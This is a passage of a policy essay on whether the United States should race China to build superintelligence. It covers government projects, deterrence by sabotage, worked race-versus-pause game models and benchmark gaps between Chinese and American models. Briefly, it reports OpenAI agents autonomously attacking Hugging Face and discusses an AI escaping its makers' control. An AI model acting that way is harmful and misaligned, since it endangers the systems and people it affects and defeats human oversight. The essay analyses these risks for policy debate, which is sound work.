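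They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive domain and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part of this definition describes human-level AI, while the second describes something close to superintelligence. They asked that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also asked that the defence secretary give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the Pentagon's ordering system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

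The commissioners proposed much less than Aschenbrenner described. They did not ask for a merger, a secret site or a government chain of command. One of them, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the project "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. ThePrint reported that another, Jacob Helberg, gave faster permits for data centres as an example of how a public-private partnership could help. Permits and purchase orders are ordinary industrial policy, and the comparison with the Manhattan Project makes them sound more unusual than they are.

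The commissioners also barely explained why they put AGI first. Their introduction to the recommendations covers Chinese subsidies, Taiwan and the war in Ukraine, among other topics. It mentions AI once, in a list of industries that China hopes to dominate, and does not mention AGI.

There is no sign that Congress created the programme. A year later, the commission did not list AGI among the topics of its *2025 Annual Report to Congress*. This doesn't prove that the members had changed their minds, because the Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reports that one of their top ten recommendations, on the race in AI and other advanced technologies, was in a classified annex. In public, they used their most ambitious language for a national goal for quantum computing by 2030, again warning that the first country to succeed might gain an irreversible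 advantage.

### What Washington did

In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy, its laboratories, universities and AI companies to build a shared platform of supercomputers, data and models for scientific research. The project uses AI to speed up science and has no mandate to build superintelligence. Trump wrote in the order that America was in a race for "global technology dominance" and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". One reason for the comparison is that the department and its laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, as the order notes. The investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here* quoted Trump's lines and said the announcement could change the course of the race to superintelligence.

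The measures of 2026 dealt mostly with oversight. A June order concerned the review of models before their release. On 29 September, several AI company heads signed a voluntary accord at the White House. KIOS's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that the accord includes internal and external reviews of the companies' work. Trump called it "morally binding", which implies that it can't be enforced in court. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", a change in name only, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*.

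On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that it will not work as an AI research laboratory. Clayton has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and how the federal government should respond. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents, and recommend better responses under the government's existing powers.

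Clayton shares the belief behind a government-led project but doesn't seem to want the government to build the AI itself. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and he told CNBC that no American should consider a pause a good strategy.

Aschenbrenner got some of the sequence right. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which is close to the autonomous hacking he had suggested as a trigger. Opinion in Washington soured on AI, partly because of such incidents and partly because voters feared for their jobs. He did not foresee that an administration so determined to win would respond by asking the companies to supervise themselves. There is also little sign of the non-proliferation regime he described. Trump accepted a hotline with Beijing in September, but said days later that he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI.

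Aschenbrenner could answer that governments always start this way. In 1939, after Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about an atomic bomb, officials formed a committee on uranium and gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. The full programme began more than two years later. Clayton's force could likewise lead to a full programme, and Aschenbrenner's window runs until the end of 2028.

No company in 1939 was going to build an atomic bomb with its own money, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) observe in *Superintelligence Strategy* that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. A government has less reason to take over AI development when companies are paying for it, unless it comes to fear those companies or concludes that they can't keep their secrets.

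### Whether rivals would let it finish

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, but Schmidt and Wang had done as much as almost anyone to persuade Washington that it was in a race with China. Wang had taken out his advertisement about winning the "AI War" two months before the paper appeared.

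*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that China would have a strong reason to stop a US government project to build advanced AI before it finished. If the Americans lost control of their AI, China would be in danger along with everyone else, and if they kept control, they could use it to dominate China. China could start by spying and then sabotage the training, for example by bribing or blackmailing insiders to corrupt the data. It could also attack the power supply or cooling systems and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres. Building the data centres underground would take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

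Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They think the AI powers are already in this standoff. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell ordinary AI services from a bid for domination.

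Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the premises of the project's supporters, who assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. If China can steal the project's results, it can keep up and the United States gains little; if it can't, it has a motive to attack. They see three possible ways to avoid this dilemma. China might not realise what is at stake, but then the United States would have no need to race. The United States might hide its progress, but that is hard to do with enormous data centres. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety.

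Aschenbrenner anticipates attacks and wants the government to protect the data centres against them. He could add that the threat doesn't depend on who owns the project, since a private company on the verge of a military monopoly would frighten China just as much and be easier to sabotage. This is a fair point against anyone who uses MAIM to defend the present arrangement. The danger comes from seeking a monopoly, and a government could not deny seeking one if that were its programme's stated purpose.

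Another reply is that a monopoly may be impossible. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. An American project would then be less threatening to China but also less useful to Americans. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders who wrongly feared losing their deterrent might still be quick to attack in a crisis.

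Hendrycks and his co-authors would have governments rely instead on the threat of sabotage, because they expect states to break any treaty that has no force behind it. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about agreement because they see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. Advocates of racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

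In one illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine. With these payoffs, an agreement can hold even if each country strongly doubts the other, so inspectors don't have to catch every violation.

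The argument depends mainly on the figure of 2, which is low because Katzke and Futerman think a lone racer would probably face war, lose control of its AI or ruin its own democracy. Someone who thought a careful democracy could win safely might put it above 10, and then racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman also concede that a state can have reason to race even if it fears disaster. If American leaders saw a 10% chance of losing control of their own AI and a 20% chance that China would otherwise build advanced AI, they would go ahead, provided they considered the two outcomes equally bad. An agreement would have to reduce that 20% chance to change their minds.

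Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could detect a superintelligence project because it would need data centres that satellites can see and would look different from civilian AI. The second claim has become harder to believe, because companies now sell their frontier models to the public and also use them to build the next generation. Inspectors could easily find the data centre but would struggle to tell which of the work inside it belonged to a superintelligence project.

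### Who would hold the power

Aschenbrenner wants the state in charge because a company with superintelligence could stage a coup. Katzke and Futerman see the same risk in a state project, since the few officials controlling a superintelligence that can defeat foreign armies could also use it to defeat domestic opposition. A race makes this worse, because a rushed project would work in secret and without public debate. Winning the race could therefore end the American democracy that supporters wanted the project to defend.

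Aschenbrenner replies that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to. Laws, courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented this for more than two centuries, and he trusts them "regardless of the Administration". He also wants more oversight than the original Manhattan Project had, which Congress knew nothing about. He suggests the Senate should confirm the project's key officials and allies could provide a further check.

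He points out a weakness in his own argument. In a footnote about private companies, he says that a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need the employees' cooperation, because AI would already be doing most of their work. The same would be true of a president and the army, since generals can block an order by refusing it only while they are needed to carry it out. Katzke and Futerman therefore want superintelligence to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Designing such a system is partly a political problem, and they doubt that anyone would have time to solve it during a race.

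### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The Manhattan Project ended with a clear test of whether the bomb worked, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing depends on superintelligence resembling the bomb, in that a single development would change the military balance almost at once. If AI improves gradually and spreads through the economy, other countries can keep up, and no single programme will win the contest. Rendall and colleagues add that governments can count planes and missiles but can't reliably measure what an AI system can do, so rivals could easily disagree about who is ahead.

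Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence could also act on its own and make plans against the project that lost control of it. Hendrycks and his co-authors report that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials racing China might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence.

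*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, still relies heavily on the nuclear comparison. It treats advanced chips as the uranium of AI and takes its theory of deterrence from the Cold War. The comparison works reasonably well for chips, which are scarce physical objects made in a few places, but less well for deterrence. Everyone can see a nuclear explosion and work out who is responsible, while sabotage that quietly corrupts a training run may be indistinguishable from an ordinary bug. The paper counts this as an advantage because it limits the diplomatic damage, but it also means that a country could blame a rival for its own engineers' mistakes.

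Aschenbrenner acknowledges in a footnote that his half-private project would be unprecedented for a weapon of mass destruction, since American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a complete one. The companies in his project would know how to build the weapon before the state did, and would own most of the equipment.

### Working inside the project

Aschenbrenner tells his colleagues that if the call comes, "it will be our duty to serve the free world". He says the core researchers would face "extreme vetting" and constant monitoring, work in a SCIF (a secure room for handling classified information), and have "reduced freedom to leave". He does not explain whether this refers to quitting, travelling or joining a competitor. He also expects the pleasant working conditions of San Francisco to disappear.

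Many of the people now developing advanced AI might not be allowed to work on a government-led project. American security clearances normally go only to citizens, and Hendrycks and his co-authors assume that a large share of the project's top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. The government could exclude them and lose their skills to its rivals, or make exceptions and accept a greater risk of spying. Katzke and Futerman add that strict security might put off talented people who could have passed the vetting.

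Anyone who did join would have less freedom to object. Companies already restrict what their employees can say, and OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner after he shared a safety document, but he could still publish 165 pages on where he thought the technology was heading. If the government had classified that document, he could have gone to prison for sharing it. The employees who signed the pacing petition in 2026 would also have had a harder time, because people with clearances can have opinions about a secret programme but can't publish the evidence for them.

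Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check the project. Amodei wants companies to give outside evaluators the same access their employees have, and Katzke and Futerman list whistleblowing among the ways to verify an agreement with China. Both depend on people who can see the work and are free to talk about it. A merger would leave fewer such people, and researchers who lost faith in the project would have no rival American laboratory to join.

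## Whether China is racing to build superintelligence

The third premise of the race argument is that China can build superintelligence and is trying to. "China" could mean the country's AI companies or its government. Several of the companies say they want to build AGI, while the government writes mostly about spreading AI through the economy. Neither looks likely to build superintelligence first while American companies keep working on it, though Chinese companies are close enough to worry about.

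### What the companies want

The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, have all said they want to build AGI. Even Transformer's largely sceptical history of the race framing acknowledges this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, lists Alibaba and Meta among the organisations that explicitly aim for superintelligence.

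Chinese companies have had much less money to pursue superintelligence. When Transformer compared Zhipu with OpenAI, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. But raising money is getting easier. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July. The July valuation was about 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million, so investors presumably expect the business to grow a great deal.

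People in China also disagree about what AGI is. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less momentous than the English. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. Zhu doubts that ever-larger language models will produce it. If most Chinese developers agreed with him, they would be in a different race from the one Aschenbrenner describes. But DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, build large language models much like the American ones.

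### What the government wants

China could fulfil its 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 without building a machine smarter than a person. The most comprehensive statement of current strategy is the AI+ Initiative, which resembles Internet+, a 2015 programme for bringing the internet into other industries. The AI+ planners want companies to use AI widely, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the initiative. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only in a promise to "explore development paths" towards it.

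In an article for the People's Daily, China's main economic planning agency compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country can adopt electricity late and still do well out of it. Amadori and colleagues use the term "replacement doctrine" for a similar view, that AI will take over much of the work people do but won't let one state overpower the rest. The strong form of the race argument relies on what they call the dominance doctrine, the belief that AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage. Chinese officials who believed this would probably want to pool the country's scarce chips in one programme, but Transformer reports no concerted move to do so.

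The American government hasn't pooled compute or started a superintelligence project either, yet its officials say openly that they are in a race. In both countries, private companies are racing with help from the state. The absence of a Chinese Manhattan Project is only modestly reassuring to someone who fears what the Communist Party would do with superintelligence. Even if the Party hadn't planned the technology, it could take control once DeepSeek or Alibaba had built it.

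Beijing's answer to Amodei's September essay didn't reveal much about its plans. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that spreading fear, confrontation and ruthless competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*. An article published the day before is more informative. In it Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused "hostile forces" of using AI for propaganda that threatened China's political system, and said people were using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as weapons. If he believes this, he has good reason to want Chinese models that are at least as capable.

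Xi Jinping said in July that AI should always remain under human control. This doesn't rule out building superintelligence, since the Americans who are trying to build it also want to keep it under control.

Chinese officials may also find loss of control hard to imagine. According to a New York Times article relayed by the news site Minval, people in China tend to see warnings of AI doom as typically Western, or as a trick to slow down Chinese companies. One person quoted in the article said the authorities can cut off a city's electricity and take away people's phones, and asked how anyone could convince the Party that something inside a computer was a threat. The government requires labels on AI-made content and keeps a register of models, but its regulation concentrates on specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

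This attitude has mixed implications for the race argument. Leaders who think that no AI could overpower the state have little reason to expect a decisive strategic advantage from building one first, but they also have little reason to slow down for safety.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Testers usually measure the gap by finding the American model that performs about as well as the Chinese one and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many tests. CAISI uses tests from several fields. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares only cyberattack skills. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a figure across dozens of tests.

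| Source | Chinese models | Skills tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | General | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattack | 4 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours | Best models, 2026 | General | 6½ |

These figures are close to ChinaTalk's six or seven months. AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so Chinese models seemed to be catching up. But AISI compared them with American models released up to February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result didn't show whether open models would match them, and cautioned against drawing conclusions about other skills.

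Some reports say the performance gap between American and Chinese AI models has nearly closed. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the best American model 2.7% ahead, and Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October.

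A small percentage difference in scores can represent a lot of time. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in December 2025, and DeepSeek's V3.2, released the same month, scored 144.6. That is less than 5% lower, but OpenAI's o4-mini had already scored 144.9 in April 2025, so DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

How close Chinese models appear to American ones also depends on the task used to compare them. Many people thought that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had practically caught up with Anthropic's best model. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek report, describes a test in which seven models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. The job cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. Most of the sites worked perfectly, so the test can show which model is cheapest but not which is most capable.

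The gap between Chinese and American models was wider on the harder tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best American models managed to run code of their choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Chinese models are competitive for much of the work that businesses pay for, but the race argument concerns the hardest tasks.

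By November 2026 American models seemed to be extending their lead. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months. On the index it cites, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, although a recent change in the index's methods had slightly hurt Chinese models. An American model also ranked first that month on SuperCLUE, which tests models for a Chinese audience. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* reports scores of 73.62 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 61.46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

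Chips are the most likely explanation. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China, up from ten or eleven times in earlier estimates, though the methods may differ. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has postponed new models for lack of chips, after Washington tightened the rules for Asian data centres that rent compute to Chinese firms. IBTimes Australia's *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?* reports that DeepSeek is preparing a major shift to Chinese-made chips. Anthropic predicted in May that closing the rental loophole would widen the gap. These early reports are consistent with that prediction but cover only a few weeks.

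China could still build superintelligence first. A Chinese lab could discover a method that needs fewer chips, or steal an American model's weights. American companies could also pause for longer than their lead. But 80,000 Hours argues that Chinese companies have kept up partly thanks to American chips and models. A company that depends on copying the leader can follow closely but will struggle to overtake it.

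### The case that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, made the best-known case against the race framing in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He calls it a dangerous fiction that the United States and China are racing each other towards a decisive strategic advantage. He doesn't rule out such an advantage, and Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that AI could plausibly reach a point where the leader can hold on to its lead indefinitely. An article in Transformer, based partly on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that American policymakers have projected their own hopes and fears about AGI onto China.

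The main evidence that China is not racing to build superintelligence is its official plans. Another sign is that Chinese companies let anyone download and run most of their best models for free. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase use Chinese models on locally hosted servers, according to El Financiero. If the Chinese government thought that the next model or the one after would decide a war, it would be strange to let companies hand such models to Americans. Giving models away is a sensible commercial strategy for companies that are behind and need customers.

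Proponents of racing can fairly reply that governments don't announce their most important weapons programmes, and that Roosevelt kept the Manhattan Project secret. If Chinese leaders had concluded that superintelligence would decide the balance of power, they might well keep publishing documents about AI in factories. Their silence about superintelligence is therefore weak evidence that they aren't racing to build it. But the critics also have evidence of what China does. A secret programme would need a great many advanced chips, and if it were taking them from Chinese companies, somebody would probably notice.

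Proponents also point to military uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of Meta's open models to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. China's army plainly wants AI, but so does America's, and a chatbot that sorts intelligence reports is far from superintelligence. The Reuters story supports the weak form of premise 1, in which AI matters greatly to national power, but not the claim that the Chinese state is racing towards a decisive advantage.

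A better reason for caution is that intentions can change quickly. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, attributes China's emphasis on adoption partly to its having fewer advanced chips and less capital than America, but strong industry and plenty of sector-specific data. On that account, Chinese leaders might think differently if Huawei began making enough good chips, or if AI systems visibly began to design their own successors. In about eight months, Amodei went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to demanding one, and Xi could change his mind just as fast in the other direction.

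US planners shouldn't assume that China will stay out of a race to superintelligence. But if the critics are right that China isn't racing now, it would start with less compute and weaker models than the United States. The United States would then have more time than talk of a race implies, and could use some of it to make AI safe.

### Who gains from the race framing

Many of the people who warn about China could profit from government spending on AI. Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, has said that either America will own AI or its adversaries will. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Transformer also reports that the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million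 in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These figures don't show that the warnings caused the spending, since China's progress might have justified some of it, but the contractors clearly benefited.

OpenAI has talked about a race with China for longer than most. According to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response. It cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, bring more AI into government and loosen the copyright rules on training data.

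Companies often cite the rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic uses it to defend chip controls and Nvidia to oppose them, and each position suits the company's own interests.

The framing has been especially useful to opponents of regulation. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman later launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies they thought would help China gain superiority in AI.

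In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. He cites a proposal in Congress to ban state AI regulation for ten years, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China. The proposal passed the House in May 2025 but never became law. Abiri argues that the case for such measures depends on three assumptions: that faster development produces a lasting lead, that regulation greatly slows companies, and that the lead is worth more to national security than the rules.

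Abiri objects to the first assumption because he thinks AI spreads too quickly for any lead to last. He cites a gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This figure has the same weakness as Stanford's later one, and Epoch's measure suggests the lead has held at about seven months. A seven-month lead is still too short to support the Regulation Sacrifice unless a few months would be decisive. Abiri is also too confident that rules help innovation. He credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD, but cars are a poor guide to what safety testing would cost an AI company.

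Talk of a race with China isn't always used to argue for deregulation. 观察者网's *不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), a Chinese article based on Guardian reporting, says that Anthropic has spent millions of dollars lobbying for more regulation and safety measures, while promising to oppose any policy that it thinks would give China a chance to overtake. It adds that AI companies have hired former senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations for their policy teams, which helps them make such arguments in Washington.

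*The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, published by the left-wing site Common Dreams, goes much further than Transformer. It argues that the "China threat" is a performance that executives and officials use to justify an unpopular technology, and cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. That opposition explains why an executive might invoke China whether or not the threat was real, so it can't show that the threat is unreal.

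People with a stake in a claim may still be right, and critics of the framing have interests and connections too. The Chinese state would like America to drop its chip controls, and Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic. It is better to check each claim against people who don't benefit from it. Altman's 2017 claim that China had an AGI Manhattan Project did not convince the official who looked back on it. Chinese companies' own behaviour gives much stronger support to Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs are short of chips.

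### Whether the framing could cause the race

Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that talk of a race could become self-fulfilling. If Americans keep telling Chinese leaders that superintelligence will bring permanent dominance, and that America intends to build it first, those leaders may eventually believe it and start a crash programme of their own. American hawks would then cite that programme as proof that they had been right.

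Something like this may have happened during the Cold War. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 American satellites had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States went on to build about a thousand of its own. The Soviets then expanded their forces until they had roughly caught up. Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one.

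China shows signs of a similar reaction. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which says the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Chip controls have also pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei, and Chen's article treats American AI models as weapons aimed at the Chinese state.

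American rhetoric doesn't fully explain China's AI ambitions, however. China adopted its goal of leading in AI before most of the race talk began, and its companies have commercial reasons to want AGI. American words and policies are more likely to influence the Chinese government, which could decide to combine scattered companies into a national project. So far they seem to have made the government more suspicious without leading it to start such a project. If that changed, outsiders might first notice Beijing concentrating chips in a few places, or Chinese companies no longer giving away their best models.

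## Whether rivalry makes racing the right choice

Suppose the critics are wrong about China's intentions, and its government does set out to build superintelligence first. Many people think the United States would then be in a prisoner's dilemma and have to race.

That reasoning assumes one country wins. If the AI might instead escape its makers' control and harm both countries, the right choice also depends on how likely that is and how much worse it would be than losing to a rival.

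### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Two countries each choose whether to race or to pace. Winning is worth 100 points, losing is worth −50, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to both countries, whoever caused it. If both pace, each gets 20. If both race, each wins half the time, so a race that ends safely is worth 25 to each on average.

Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if both countries race, and *r* the chance if only one does. The expected payoffs are then:

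- If both race, each gets 25(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*.
- If only one races, it gets 100(1 − *r*) − 1,000*r*.
- A country that paces while its rival races gets −50(1 − *r*) − 1,000*r*.

| This country | Its rival | *p* = 0.10, *r* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.10, *r* = 0.08 | *p* = 0.16, *r* = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paces | Paces | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Races | Paces | 45 | 12 | 12 |
| Paces | Races | −97.5 | −126 | −126 |
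| Races | Races | −77.5 | −77.5 | −139 |

When *r* is 0.05 and *p* is 0.10, racing is better for each country whatever its rival does. A country that races gets 45 instead of 20 if its rival paces, and −77.5 instead of −97.5 if its rival races. So both countries race and get −77.5 each, though each would get 20 if both paced.

If *r* rises to 0.08, racing alone yields only 12, so a country that expects its rival to pace will pace too. It will still race if it expects the rival to race, because −77.5 is better than −126. Pacing is the better choice only if a country is at least 86% sure its rival will pace. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a one-in-nine chance was enough, because a country lost little by being the only one to pace.

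If *p* then rises to 0.16, pacing is best whatever the rival does. If the rival races, a country gets −139 by joining and −126 by staying out.

Only the chance of losing control changed between these results. Two officials could agree on how good an American victory would be and how bad a Chinese one would be, and still disagree about racing because one puts *r* at 5% and the other at 8%. With these payoffs, racing against a rival that paces stops being worthwhile when *r* passes about 7.3%, and nobody can measure the risk that precisely.

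The choice also depends on the payoffs. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to mean permanent tyranny might value it at −500. At *p* = 0.16 and *r* = 0.08, that person would still pace alongside a trustworthy rival but would race if the rival raced.

### Four outcomes of a two-player race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out a fuller version of this game. Most of them are at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be safe. Their preprint has not been through peer review. They use four parameters:

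- The capability gap is how far the stronger state, the frontrunner, is ahead of the weaker one, the laggard, in things such as compute and research.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where coming second is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is relative to the value of a safe win. If *C* is 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
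- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, stands for doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take.

Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses runs no such risk and can still win, though it is less likely to beat a racing rival. Roussel and colleagues' "moratorium" is therefore closer to pacing than to a ban.

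An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing its own choice alone. In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is for both to pause. In Preemption, it is for both to race. In Trust, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

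The formulas in their appendix show how afraid states would have to be. If the two are level, the winner takes everything and *σ* is 0.1, the result is Preemption when *C* is below about 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9. The middle range is wide because pausing alone achieves little. A state that pauses against a racing rival cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, while the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%.

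A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If *W* stays at 1 and *σ* rises to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues attribute this second drop to doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, which makes a sprint less attractive. But one of the two states always wins in their formulas, so *σ* measures how much luck decides the contest. Representing doubt that the prize exists would require a different model.

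Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than critics think, because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, opinion polls, the Biden administration's executive order and the founding of government safety institutes. This is good evidence of what researchers and voters think, but weaker evidence of the American government's view, since Trump revoked Biden's order and has called the dangers exaggerated.

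Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk after looking at surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Those researchers were judging advanced AI in general, so their answers cannot be used to tell how much of the danger comes from racing, or whether pausing would remove it.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real states choose repeatedly, that more than two could compete, and that elections may push governments towards short-term decisions. They also leave out Amodei's proposal of continuing more carefully, though they expect it could be the best choice in some narrow range of circumstances.

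### What racing adds and what it wins

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and Rendall and colleagues, argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit and that the winner might gain less than expected.

Much of the added danger comes from lost time. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that safety tests depend on developers' restraint, since finding that a model is dangerous is of little use if its developer can't risk holding it back.

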